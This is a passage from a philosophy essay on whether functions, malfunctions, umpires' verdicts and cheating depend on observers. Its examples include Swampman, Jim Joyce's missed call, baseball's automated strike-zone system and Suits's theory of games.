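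Searle avoids this result by letting natural hearts have functions, but he holds that conscious observers assign them. A heart causes blood to move. As Bolender notes in *Real Algorithms*, a defence of the computer theory of the mind against Searle, it also makes a thumping noise and exerts a gravitational pull on the moon. When we call pumping its function, we imply that it is supposed to pump, since even a heart that cannot pump has that function. Physics describes causes but includes no standard for what is supposed to happen, so Searle concludes that the standard comes from our values. Biologists take it for granted that survival is good, which lets them discover that hearts are for pumping. If we cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, hearts would be for thumping and a noisier heart would be a better one. If we valued death and extinction most, we would say that cancer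 has the function of speeding death.

This is the source claim applied to every function. It does not require anyone to watch a particular heart, or any observer to be human. But it implies that before there were creatures who could value anything, a heart that stopped moving blood had not malfunctioned.

### Functions with a history

Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973) contains a definition that mentions causes and leaves out values. The function of X is Z if and only if:

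- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts today because hearts pumped blood and so kept earlier animals alive long enough to breed. Pumping therefore meets both conditions. Thumping meets only the second, since hearts make a noise but no animal has a heart because of it. So the definition distinguishes the heart's function from its side effects without relying on our values, which Searle thought was impossible. Thumping would still be a side effect if everybody began to value it.

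Bolender describes a counterexample to Wright's definition of function that the philosopher Mark Bedau credits to Robert Van Gulick. A stick drifts down a stream and lodges against a rock, creating a backwash that pins it there. The stick is there because it produces the backwash, and the backwash is a consequence of its being there, so by Wright's definition the stick's function is to produce a backwash. Yet the stick has no function unless someone put it there for a reason. An obvious repair is to add natural selection to the definition. Hearts spread because animals whose hearts pumped left more offspring, but the stick has no such history.

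Ruth Millikan developed the historical idea further in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and if that effect helps to explain why copies still exist. Its function depends on what its ancestors did, not on what it can do itself. It need not be likely to perform that function, as with sperm, which are for fertilising eggs though hardly any do.

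Suppose a fox cub has a heart too malformed to pump any blood and dies in a wood nobody visits. Searle would say that the heart counts as malfunctioning only because observers somewhere value survival.

Taken literally, Wright's definition surprisingly implies that the cub's heart did not malfunction. The heart did not pump, so pumping was not a consequence of its being there and therefore was not its function. Von Wright's view of hammers had the same problem with the watch that had stopped altogether. Wright could reply that X stands for hearts in general, which do pump. But then he needs a reason to count this lump of muscle as a heart even though it cannot pump.

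The cub's heart did not pump. According to Millikan, it was supposed to, because it grew through the same inherited process that produced its parents' hearts, and that process still exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. This explanation involves no designer, observer or community, so if it is correct, the cub's heart fell short of a standard that did not come from anyone's purposes.

A history of selection can exclude rival standards that the adding machine's past outputs could not. Kripke's sceptic might object that hearts could be for pumping blood until 2100 and for standing still afterwards, since every heart so far fits both standards. But Millikan relies on what explains the survival of earlier animals, not on what fits their behaviour. Pumping explains their survival, and the date played no part in it. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, notes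 that Millikan also used evolutionary history to answer the sceptic about the meanings of words. He points out that this might work for "milk" or "danger", but that it is hard to see how it could for "wicket keeper". Hearts avoid that difficulty because they have been under selection for long enough, but long division has not been.

Bolender reports that Bedau had a different worry, which he illustrated with clay. A structural feature makes some clay crystals dam streams. The streams become shallow pools and dry out, and the wind carries the clay dust to other streams, where new crystals grow with the same feature. The crystals reproduce, vary, inherit features and differ in how well they spread. If selection is all that functions require, this feature is for damming streams, and a crystal that lets the water through has malfunctioned. Bedau found this hard to believe. He thought hearts differ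 from these crystals because pumping is good for the animal, while damming streams is not good for anything.

Bolender agrees that function claims imply values but denies that nature contains any, so he sides with Searle about the ordinary concept of a function. But if something can be good for O'Neill's greenfly whether or not anybody cares about them, the heart's pumping can be good for a fox in the same way, and Bedau's extra condition does not require an evaluator. Millikan's defenders could also accept that the crystals' feature has a function. That would sound odd, but it wouldn't make the cub's heart any less defective.

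### Naming the goal

Weber answered Searle in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* (2017) without making everything depend on history. He holds that a complete function claim mentions four things: a part X, a system S that contains it, an activity φ, and a goal state G. It has this form:

X's function with respect to goal state G in system S is to φ.

The claim that X's function with respect to goal state G in system S is to φ is true if and only if S's having G depends on X's φ-ing. For example, the heart's function with respect to blood circulation in the circulatory system is to pump. Weber warns against taking "goal state" too literally. Nobody has to be aiming at it, and it may be an activity such as circulation or a capacity such as the ability to survive. Without a goal state, the claim is neither true nor false, just as "the function of X is to regulate blood glucose" is neither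 until we say what X is.

Once the goal state is fixed, nothing further depends on anyone's values. A mammal would need its heart to pump in order to survive even if nobody thought survival was worth having. Weber grants that the fact might not be worth knowing in that case, but he thinks Searle confused which functions we have reason to study with which functions exist. Boghossian similarly distinguished the descriptions we find useful from the facts they describe.

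White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, supports Weber's side with an example from physics. Physicists describe large systems by a few quantities they choose, such as temperature and volume, because they could not keep track of every molecule. Their description of a melting ice cube is therefore relative to a set of concepts, but it is not relative to an observer, because the ice melts whether or not anyone is there.

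Weber's view is close to Finlay's account of "good", on which an evaluation is relative to an end and not to whoever has the end. It also leaves open a similar question about who chooses the goal state. Weber accepts that any number of capacities could serve as the goal, so a heart has infinitely many functions. For example, thumping is its function with respect to being audible through a stethoscope. He says only a few of these functions are scientifically interesting, and which ones depends on what biologists are investigating.

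Searle could accept nearly all of this, since he never denied that survival depends on pumping. He denied that pumping is the heart's function without reference to a goal, and Weber agrees that such a claim is incomplete. The missing goal matters for malfunction because a heart can be judged by many standards, as could the stone that landed near the wall. A heart that pumped well but silently would fail by the standard of being audible through a stethoscope, yet nothing would be wrong with it. If survival is the relevant goal because of biologists' interests, then biologists are evaluators in the source sense whenever they say without qualification that a heart has malfunctioned.

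However, biologists may not have to choose the goal themselves. Weber treats Millikan's account as a special case of his own, in which the goal state is the fitness of ancestors. In that case, the history of selection determines the goal. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, explain functions as contributions to goals. Other philosophers hold that an organism sets its own goal by keeping itself alive.

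Weber's formula has another difficulty, which he mentions but defers. A patient on a dialysis machine no longer depends on her kidneys to balance the salt and water in her body. The formula therefore implies that this is not her kidneys' function and that they can't be failing at it, even though she is on the machine because they failed. The fox cub raises the same problem, since its survival could not depend on pumping that never took place. Weber can say that S is a type of system, so the formula asks only that mammals in general depend on hearts that pump. He then needs a reason to judge an unusual animal by its type. Millikan finds that reason in the animal's ancestry.

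### Swampman

An account that relies on ancestry has trouble with anything that has no ancestors. Donald Davidson described such a case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts, because it has never met the people it greets or learned the words it utters.

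Philosophers of biology discuss a natural counterpart to the machine that fell from the sky, Swampman's heart. It pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but no inherited process produced it, so it is not a copy of earlier hearts in Millikan's sense and has no function on her account. If one of its arteries blocks the next day and it stops, her account implies that it has not malfunctioned, although a surgeon would find the same damage as in any other patient.

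Millikan accepted this consequence. She had considered an accidental double in her 1984 book and concluded that, strictly speaking, it would not even have a heart, because "heart" names things with a certain history. This seems to conflict with how people learned about organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* recounts how the ancient physician Galen, who knew nothing about natural selection, explained every part of the body by its function. Millikan replies that her theory is about what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. People could recognise water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and a liquid that merely looked like water would not be water. If functions are like that, our reaction to Swampman is mostly evidence about how we use words, and only weak evidence about functions.

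This defence is fair for hearts, but less convincing if the mind also consists of functions. Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, object that Millikan's account conflicts with the plausible principle that a creature's mind depends on local conditions. Suppose Swampman burns its hand and screams. It would be strange if it felt nothing merely because it had no ancestors. One could keep the historical account for organs and look for a different account of pain, though the historical account would then be less general.

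Weber's account applies to Swampman while the heart is beating, because Swampman's survival depends on the pumping just as ours does. When the heart stops, Swampman loses something it needs to live, and that is bad for it. People who are sure that this heart has malfunctioned may be responding to that harm. If so, they disagree little with Millikan, since she can accept that Swampman is harmed and deny only that the heart was supposed to prevent the harm.

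History causes problems in less fanciful cases too. Some cave fish have eyes that cannot see. Their distant ancestors' eyes spread because they could see, but the fish have lived in darkness for many thousands of generations, and it seems wrong to call all their eyes defective. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) deals with this by counting only recent selection. There may be no exact answer to how recent the selection must be when eyes are just beginning to degenerate. The fox cub is a clear case wherever we draw the line, because its parents' hearts were still keeping them alive.

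### Disease

Doctors have the same dispute about malfunction. Peter Sedgwick claimed in *Illness: Mental and Otherwise* (1973) that nature contains no illnesses or diseases. He argued that an old man's broken thigh bone has no more significance in nature than a leaf snapping off its twig in autumn, and that cholera bacteria in a human gut are no more an illness in nature than the bacteria that turn milk sour. Even potato blight is a human invention in his view, because if we wanted to grow the parasite instead of the potatoes, we would say we were feeding our crop. Sedgwick was opposing critics of psychiatry who thought that physical illness is objective while mental illness is only a value judgement. He replied that all illness depends on human values, so mental illness is no less real than physical illness.

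The potatoes are in the same position as O'Neill's greenfly. If farmers changed which organism they wanted, they would stop saying "blight", but the potato plants would still rot and die. Sedgwick's example shows that the word reflects the farmer's interests, but it doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong in the plant. The autumn leaf is also a weak comparison for a broken thigh bone, because trees shed their leaves as part of how they normally live through the winter, whereas the break stops a leg from doing what legs normally do.

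Christopher Boorse tried to define "normally" here without reference to values. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he began with a reference class, an age group of one sex of a species. A part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution to the survival and reproduction of members of that class. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below its typical efficiency. If a sixty-year-old woman's heart pumps far less blood than is typical of women her age, she has a disease, even if no doctor has examined her and she does not mind. Boorse reserved "illness" for a disease that is bad for the person and gives her a claim to treatment. He could therefore accept Sedgwick's view of illness and disagree with him only about disease.

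Boorse's definition does not depend on ancestry, so Swampman can have heart disease, provided that it counts as a man of Davidson's age. But if a genetic change weakened nearly every human heart, feeble pumping would become statistically typical, and hardly anyone's heart would count as diseased. Boorse added a clause to cover limitations caused by the environment, with tooth decay in mind, but it would not cover an inherited weakness. Millikan could still say that all those hearts were malfunctioning, at least until selection had favoured feeble ones for long enough.

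The definition also leaves some choices to people. Boorse admitted that only convention can determine how far below average an organ's function must fall before the organ is diseased. In this respect diseases are like American apple grades, whose cut-offs officials choose. Elselijn Kingma argued in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007) that Boorse had not justified comparing people by age and sex rather than by other traits. If heavy drinkers were compared only with each other, for example, a damaged liver might count as normal.

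These choices matter for borderline hearts, but hardly for the fox cub's. A heart that moves no blood falls below any cut-off a vet might pick. It would be typical only in a class of cubs with hearts like that, and if we could choose classes that way, no organ would ever be diseased. Searle would be more likely to ask why the goals should be survival and reproduction rather than thumping. Boorse's answer was that organisms are directed towards some goals and not others, whatever we think. When a healthy fox loses blood, its heart beats faster and its vessels narrow, so blood keeps reaching its brain, but no part of the fox adjusts to keep the thumping loud.

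## Winning, losing and the authority of the judge

In many sports, a result counts only once an official has announced it, whereas a fox's heart can stop without a vet to certify it. A baseball runner may stay at first base if the umpire calls him safe and must leave the field if the umpire calls him out. His official status is verdict-dependent, meaning that he has it because an authorised judge says so. Official results are therefore the best evidence for the verdict claim, although the hedge maze example counted against it.

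### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined this kind of authority in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He used a game to show that the distinction between a final decision and a correct one matters, even though a supreme court has the last word and nobody's rights or duties change when a critic calls its decision wrong.

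In many competitive games the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. Suppose they then appoint a scorer and add a rule that his rulings are final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has still made a mistake.

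Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. The scorer's rulings would be final too, but he would have nothing to get right or wrong, so it would make no sense to ask whether he was infallible. People might enjoy such a game if the scorer chose with some regularity, but it would be a different game from cricket.

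When a player in scorer's discretion says "that's a run" before the ruling, he can only be predicting what the scorer will say. A cricketer who says it is applying the scoring rule, just as the scorer is about to do. If the scorer rules against him, the cricketer has to accept the ruling, but he has not made a false prediction.

This also helps with the regress in Randell's judgemental systems, where only a higher judge could say that a judge was mistaken. Hart agreed that appeals must end with somebody, and that this person will be fallible. The last judge ends the dispute, but the rule determines whether he decided it correctly, so he can be wrong even if no higher judge says so.

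Hart thought that rules leave some cases unsettled, a feature he called open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may not settle whether a child can bring a toy car with an electric motor. Whoever decides has to choose, and the choice makes the rule more definite. The verdict claim is partly right in such cases, as it was for borderline apples, but awarding a run to a batsman who never moved is clearly not a borderline case.

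Judges as a group also help to keep the rule in force, as the villagers do with the rule about hedges. Hart held that a standard for judges exists only while most of them accept and use it. A few bad rulings leave cricket as it was, but if the scorer kept ignoring the scoring rule and the players went along with him, they would no longer be playing cricket. This dependence on judges supports the source claim, but it does not mean that a single judge can make his own ruling correct.

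### Tracking a fact or determining it

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The question remains even if the gods love all and only pious things, because it is about which fact explains the other.

The philosopher Crispin Wright used this question to distinguish judgements that track a fact from judgements that determine it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* presents his account as a test for whether a quality depends on our judgement. It starts from a statement that both sides can accept:

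In good conditions, a competent judge will judge that a thing is F if and only if it is F.

If judgements track the fact, competent judges in good conditions would judge that a thing is F because they can detect that it is. If judgements determine the fact, the thing is F because those judges would judge that it is.

Wright thought we can describe good conditions for judging colour, such as daylight, a clear view and normal eyesight, without first assuming which things are red, but that we can't do the same for shape. To judge whether a table is square, we may have to look at it from several positions. This works only if the table keeps the same shape while we walk round it, so our description of good conditions already assumes that the table has a shape of its own. Wright also ruled out describing good conditions as "whatever it takes to get the answer right", because judgements made under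 good conditions would then be trivially correct on every subject. Kripke objected similarly to asking what a machine would do "if its parts never failed".

Only judgements made in good conditions count, as in the account of green that O'Neill described. So an umpire with a blocked view could make a mistake even if outs depended on umpires in Wright's sense.

But they don't seem to depend on umpires in that way. To call a play at first base well, an umpire needs a clear view, close attention and a knowledge of the rules, whereas people can see that a car is red without knowing any rules. Under the rules, the umpire must judge whether the ball reached the base before the runner, and, as with the lost runner, we can state that test without mentioning a judge. The test also explains why good umpires tend to agree, since on ordinary plays their judgements track whether the ball arrived first.

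### Three umpires and a perfect game

In an old baseball joke, three umpires explain how they work. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Griffioen (2015), in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, uses the joke to set out a baseball version of the Euthyphro question. The first umpire tries to report the facts and admits he can get them wrong. The second, on the most natural reading, tries to report the facts and claims he never gets them wrong. The third holds that his calls determine the facts. His view goes further than Wright's account of colour because it lets any call of his determine the facts, even one made in poor conditions.

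Bill Klem, a celebrated umpire of the early twentieth century, seems to have held more than one of these views. Griffioen quotes him as saying that a player "was out because I said he was out", which is the third umpire's position. The Baseball Hall of Fame's *Perfect sportsmen* also quotes him as saying "In my heart, I never missed one", which is a boast only if his calls could have been wrong.

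The best-known test of the joke took place on 2 June 2010. Armando Galarraga, pitching for the Detroit Tigers, had put out 26 Cleveland batters in a row. He needed one more for a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches a base. Only 20 major-league pitchers had ever thrown one. Jason Donald hit a weak ground ball, and the first baseman threw it to Galarraga, who was covering first base. The ball arrived before Donald did, but the umpire, Jim Joyce, called him safe.

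Joyce watched a recording after the game, saw his mistake and apologised to Galarraga. "I just cost that kid a perfect game," he said, according to ESPN's *Selig won't reverse call*. The commissioner of baseball, Bud Selig, let the call stand. But Galarraga, who had needed an extra out to finish the game, still considered it perfect. "I know that I pitched a perfect game. The first 28-out perfect game," he said, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Unfortunately the wrong call must stand*.

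Joyce's claim that he deprived Galarraga of a perfect game is compatible with Galarraga's claim that he pitched one. Joyce was talking about the official result, which he could deny Galarraga only because it depended on his call. Galarraga was applying the definition of a perfect game to what had happened on the field, as the players in Hart's game apply the scoring rule after the scorer has ruled.

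Joyce's apology makes sense only if he had got something wrong. The recording showed him where the ball and Donald's foot had been. If "out" had meant only "called out by Joyce", no recording of the play could have shown him a mistake, because he had called Donald safe and knew it. Selig could have overruled Joyce and given Galarraga an official perfect game, but neither man's ruling could change whether the ball got there first.

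### Was Joyce wrong?

Griffioen nevertheless argues that Joyce's call was not false. She separates three facts: Donald did not reach the base before the ball, Joyce called him safe, and Donald was safe. In her view, being safe means having a right to stay on the base, and Donald had that right because Joyce gave it to him. The call was therefore more like an order than a report, and orders are neither true nor false. She calls her view restricted umpire voluntarism.

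Her main opponent is J. S. Russell. In "The Concept of a Call in Baseball" (1997), he classified calls as "verdictives", J. L. Austin's term for findings based on evidence, such as a jury's. A call states whether the runner was out and also becomes the official ruling on what happened. "Taking Umpiring Seriously" (2004), also by Russell, argues against treating calls as pure acts of authority. If they were, umpires could never make a bad call, and a contest could not be an accurate test of the players' skills.

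Griffioen replies that a call can be bad without being false. It is wrong to make a promise without intending to keep it, even though a promise is not a report. Similarly, an umpire can be biased, careless or inconsistent, or can act on a mistaken belief about the ball and the runner. She also objects that Russell needs two kinds of safeness, real and official, and that only the official kind affects who stays on base and who returns to the dugout.

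That objection shows why players care about the call, but it is compatible with Joyce having made a mistake. Griffioen herself says it would be absurd to deny that umpires can be mistaken about whether the runner beat the ball. Russell would describe Joyce's mistake as a false report that Donald was safe, and Griffioen as a false belief that led Joyce to make Donald safe. They therefore disagree partly about which fact the word "safe" names, but on either account Joyce fell short of a standard that his call did not create.

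They differ more seriously about how much of an umpire's work consists of finding facts. Griffioen thinks that an umpire may properly give a runner the benefit of the doubt when a play is too close for anyone to judge. She also imagines a runner who strips to his underwear to run the bases, which breaks no obvious rule about reaching a base. The league authorises umpires to rule on matters the written rules do not cover, and Russell himself argued in "Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?" (1999) that umpires need this discretion. A ruling on the undressed runner might well determine the answer, as a ruling on the toy car would. Joyce, however, was applying a clear rule and misjudged a close race.

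### A catch with the wrong ball

Joyce made an honest mistake. In September 2018, New York Mets third baseman Todd Frazier tricked an umpire into making one. Alex Verdugo of the Los Angeles Dodgers hit a foul ball towards the stands, and Frazier dived over the low wall after it. Verdugo would have been out if Frazier had caught the ball and held on. CBS Sports' *Mets' Todd Frazier admits to switching balls to trick umpire* (2018) quotes Frazier telling reporters that the ball came out as he landed. He picked up another ball and raised it, and the umpire, Mark Wegner, called Verdugo out.

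The ball in Frazier's hand was a rubber one that had come out of a fan's bag. Frazier said he took it for the real one at first, soon realised it wasn't, and pretended he had made the catch anyway (ABC30, *Todd Frazier admits he showed rubber ball to sell 'catch'*). He then threw it back into the stands. According to the umpiring site Close Call Sports (2018), the call ended the inning and nobody reviewed it, so the out stood.

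If Frazier had been playing scorer's discretion, his only aim would have been to get Wegner to say "out." He could fairly have done that by showing him any ball, or just by asking, so he would have had no reason to hide the rubber ball. The trick worked because Wegner was trying to find out whether Frazier had caught the ball that Verdugo hit, and Frazier knew that he hadn't. For the two days before Frazier admitted it, the official result was an out, even though he had not caught the ball.

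Frazier's deception also shows that a verdict can be wrong without the judge being at fault. Wegner may have called what he saw as carefully as anyone could. Whether Frazier cheated depends on more than whether the verdict matched the facts.

### A strike zone for a machine

Balls and strikes are harder to judge than the simple events that Joyce and Wegner had to call. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary region over home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

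The 2014 rulebook left some doubt about how far strikes depended on umpires. Griffioen notes that it defined a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire" that also met one of several criteria. If a strike needs both the call and the criteria, then a perfect pitch that the umpire does not call a strike is not a strike, and neither is a pitch over the batter's head that the umpire does call a strike, although that pitch counts against the batter. So the definition does not fully support the third umpire's view in the joke.

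In 2026 Major League Baseball gave part of the job of calling balls and strikes to a machine, the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System. The human umpire still makes the first call. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it by immediately tapping his cap or helmet, and tracking cameras then determine whether the pitch was a strike. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge is unsuccessful.

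The machine needed a zone it could measure. The traditional zone ran from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to a point midway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stood ready to swing. It was also three-dimensional, so a pitch could enter it anywhere over the plate. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), a page on the league's own statistics site, gives the dimensions of the new one:

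| Feature | ABS zone |
|---|---|
| Width | 17 inches, the width of home plate |
| Top | 53.5% of the batter's height without cleats |
| Bottom | 27% of the batter's height without cleats |
| Where the system measures the pitch | the middle of the plate, front to back |

For a batter six feet tall, the zone therefore runs from about 19.4 inches above the ground to about 38.5 inches. Crouching could lower the top of the old zone but does not change the new one. The new zone is also flat. The machine calls a ball on a curveball that passes through the old zone at the front of the plate and drops below it before the middle, which would traditionally have been a strike.

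During the regular season, players challenged 10,557 calls, or 4.35 a game, and the system overturned 5,686 of them (54%), according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) attributes the catchers' success to their steady view from directly behind the plate. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* reported that the overall rate rose to 59% (71 of 121) in the first two rounds of the playoffs.

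Players had few challenges and tried to save them for calls they thought were mistaken, so these figures do not mean that umpires got half their calls wrong. The figures also measure umpires against the new zone, which is a more exact test than anyone could have applied before 2026. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, by the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, explains that the site used to estimate the zone and penalise only near-certain errors, but has now adopted the ABS zone. The league has given a definite answer for some pitches that once fell within the open texture of "strike".

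### Where the human decision went

The machine's rulings are final, but they can be wrong. Early in the season, ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) counted a dozen challenges on pitches that fell within the system's stated margin of error. Umpire Scorecards found no sign that the league makes allowance for that margin. On such a pitch, the system may call a strike when the ball was just outside the zone, and the call will stand. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Applying Philosophy to Refereeing and Umpiring Technology* (2019) that officiating aids cannot provide the accuracy people often claim for them, and that perfect accuracy is a myth.

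The league defined the strike zone in inches and percentages, so an engineer can check the machine against that definition. If the league had instead defined a strike as whatever the system displays, the rule would have been scorer's discretion, and a loose camera could not have produced a wrong answer.

No human applies the standard on a challenged pitch, but umpires still decide most other pitches. If an umpire calls a strike on a pitch outside the zone and the batter doesn't challenge, the strike stands. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times in the regular season without challenging once, so every strike an umpire mistakenly called on him counted.

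People also set the standard that the machine applies. They chose to measure a batter's height rather than his stance, and to use the middle of the plate rather than its whole depth. These choices affect play. Fox News reported after the first month that walks had risen sharply under the new system, and noted that the league in effect had to redefine the strike zone. People also kept judging the calls after the standard was set. ABC7 found the system convincing because it "passes the eye test", meaning its calls generally look right to people who know baseball. If it had kept calling strikes on pitches that looked absurdly low, those people would have blamed the definition, even if the cameras had measured every pitch correctly.

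Baseball's camera system removed the human judge from some ball and strike calls, but people still set the standard. The human decision now comes earlier. An umpire judges one pitch at a time, in front of the batter and the crowd, and may favour somebody. The league chose the percentages that define the strike zone in advance and for everyone, so it could not use them to help a particular pitcher during a game. But if it had put the bottom of the zone at 25% of the batter's height instead of 27%, some low pitches that now count as balls would be strikes, and no camera could show which figure was correct.

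## Cheating and the rules of a practice

Todd Frazier missed his catch, but fielders miss catches in every game without cheating. If holding up the rubber ball was cheating, then players must not do it, and the rulebook is the obvious place to look for such prohibitions. On the simplest theory, a cheat is someone who deliberately breaks a written rule, and cheating does not require an observer.

This theory goes naturally with formalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes as the view that a sport is nothing more than the written rules that govern it. Formalists rely on constitutive rules, which make an activity possible by defining its moves. Searle contrasted the rules of chess with table manners. People would still eat without table manners, but without the rules of chess they could only push pieces around a board, not castle or give checkmate.

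### Suits on poker and golf

The rules of a game are part of what its players are trying to achieve. A poker player might go home richer because another player repaid a debt during the game, or because he hit someone on the head and took his money. Bernard Suits (1967) points out in *What Is a Game?* that he has not won at poker in either case. Similarly, a golfer could easily put a ball into a hole by hand, but she wants to get it there with a club, from a long way off, in as few strokes as possible.

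In other activities the rules and the goal are separate. Suits imagines seeing a colleague, Professor Snooze, asleep under a man-eating plant. To reach him in time, Suits has to run across a lawn with a sign telling people to keep off the grass. He breaks the rule and still saves Snooze. A golfer who kicks her ball into the cup has not achieved her goal at the cost of a rule, because getting it there by kicking was never the goal. The argument is:

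1. Nobody can win a game without playing it.
2. Nobody can play a game without obeying its rules.
3. A cheat disobeys the rules.
4. So a cheat is not playing, and cannot win.

Philosophers call this conclusion the logical incompatibility thesis. It fits part of what we want to say about the hedge maze, that the climber crossed the line but did not win the race, regardless of what the recorder logged. It also means that officials do not decide whether a cheater has won. Suits says that someone who lies about his golf score may receive the trophy but certainly has not won.

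Many people find the thesis absurd. In a play-off for the 2010 World Cup, Thierry Henry of France handled the ball in the build-up to the goal that knocked out Ireland. If nobody can win at football by breaking its rules, then the Irish players could have been consoled with the news that they were going to South Africa after all, according to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine. The article's position is that France won because Henry cheated.

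Suits could reply that France won only officially. But Birse (2024), in *Reconstituting Constitutive Rules*, argues that Suits never settled whether he was describing what people mean by "playing" and "winning" or recommending that they mean something else. The thesis conflicts with how nearly everyone talks about that match if it is meant as a description, while a recommendation would need some advantage over ordinary usage, and Birse finds none.

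### The cheat who seems to be playing

The thesis also leads to a paradox, which Michael Ridge stated in 2015 as four claims that cannot all be true:

- If someone is playing a game at a certain time, she is following its rules at that time.
- If someone is cheating at a game at that time, she is violating its rules.
- If someone is cheating at a game at that time, she is playing it.
- Cheating is possible.

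Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends Suits by giving up the third claim. A golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre towards the hole with her foot is not playing golf at that instant, though she may be just before and after. Suits defined the act of playing a game rather than the game itself, so one nudge need not stop the whole round from counting as golf. Wolf-Root also sets aside regulative rules, which players can break and still be playing, though they incur a penalty. A footballer who passes to a teammate in an offside position loses possession but does not stop playing football.

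Suits's view is harder to defend when the cheating lasts from start to finish. Wolf-Root invents a sprinter, Justin, who finishes first in all four of his Olympic 100-metre races with a banned drug in his body. If the ban is a rule of sprinting, Justin never sprinted against anyone, though seven other people thought he did. Wolf-Root's solution is that there are two games, one nested inside the other. Justin played and won four games of "100m dash", whose rules cover matters such as lanes and false starts. But he did not play "Olympic Games—100m Dash", a larger game that bans drugs and treats each race as a move. Wolf-Root compares this to an amateur basketball league in which a team with only four players borrows one from its opponents and outscores them, but the league records a loss. The team won the game on the court but did not make a valid move in the season.

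The nested games explain how Justin could have won something. But he cheated at the Olympic event, which on this account he did not play, so the paradox returns for that event. The maze shows the difficulty, because the climber and the postman both went over the hedges and by Suits's test neither was playing, yet only the climber cheated. Wolf-Root concedes that a constant cheat fails to play in quite a different way from someone who isn't playing baseball at the moment. A natural explanation is that the climber had entered the race. Kathleen Pearson similarly defined a cheat as someone who has contracted to take part in one activity and deliberately engages in another.

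In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero doubts that cheats want to do a different activity. He mentions Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher widely believed to have thrown spitballs, which are illegal pitches with a foreign substance on the ball. Perry wanted to get batters out at baseball, not at a similar game.

García-Carpintero's own solution is to keep constitutive rules but read them as requirements on players rather than descriptions of what anyone who is playing does. For example, chess forbids castling while in check, and there would be no point in forbidding it if it were impossible. He also cites an American chess rule under which an illegal move stands and the game continues if each player has made at least ten moves before they notice it, whereas on Suits's view there would be no game left to continue.

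This removes the second step of Suits's argument. Playing a game means being subject to its rules, and a player can break some of them and still be playing. The climber was subject to the rule about paths and broke it, so he was both a runner and a cheat, whereas the rule never applied to the postman. Wolf-Root could still insist that the climber stopped racing at the first hedge, but he would then have to explain who was cheating after that.

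### Void moves and penalties

MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, keeps Suits's thesis for chess and rejects it for sports such as hockey and football. He draws a comparison with the law, which may treat an act as void or punish it. If a will is invalid, a claim based on it fails, and a beneficiary who forged the signature also faces a penalty.

Chess tests strategy, and moving a bishop off its diagonal shows nothing about a player's strategy, so the rules specify every permissible move. MacRae treats an illegal move as void. In hockey, a slow defender may grab a faster opponent to stop him from scoring. This breaks a rule, but hockey exists partly to test speed against physical opposition, so the foul is a revealing part of the contest. The penalty is meant to restore the advantage the faster player had earned. Such fouls belong to the game even though nobody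 recommends them. Referees miss some of them, so cheats sometimes win. MacRae thinks "cheaters never win" is true only as a way of denying cheats honour, as when we say a coward is "not a man".

This explains why France beat Ireland, but the line between chess and sport is less sharp than MacRae needs. The American rule lets some illegal chess moves stand, and MacRae himself imagines a player who distracts an inexperienced opponent and moves a piece out of turn. García-Carpintero's account covers both chess and hockey. MacRae's hockey player is a problem for the simplest theory of cheating, because deliberately holding an opponent breaks a written rule, yet it's doubtful that every defender who does it is a cheat.

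### From the rulebook to the practice

The case against the rulebook as a definition of cheating has four steps:

1. Players often break rules deliberately without cheating.
2. Some cheating breaks no written rule.
3. What sorts these cases is a shared understanding of how the game is to be played.
4. So whether an act is cheating depends on a practice, not on a rulebook alone.

A good test of the first step came a few months after Henry's handball. In the last minute of extra time in a World Cup quarter-final, Luis Suárez of Uruguay stopped a Ghanaian shot on the goal line with his hands. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty. Ghana missed it, and Uruguay went through. Many people who had wanted Ghana to win called Suárez a cheat. Uruguay's coach, Óscar Tabárez, thought the word too harsh, since the rules had dealt with what Suárez did. Henry had broken the same rule against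 handling the ball, but he would be much harder to defend this way, because he kept the benefit and his team went unpunished.

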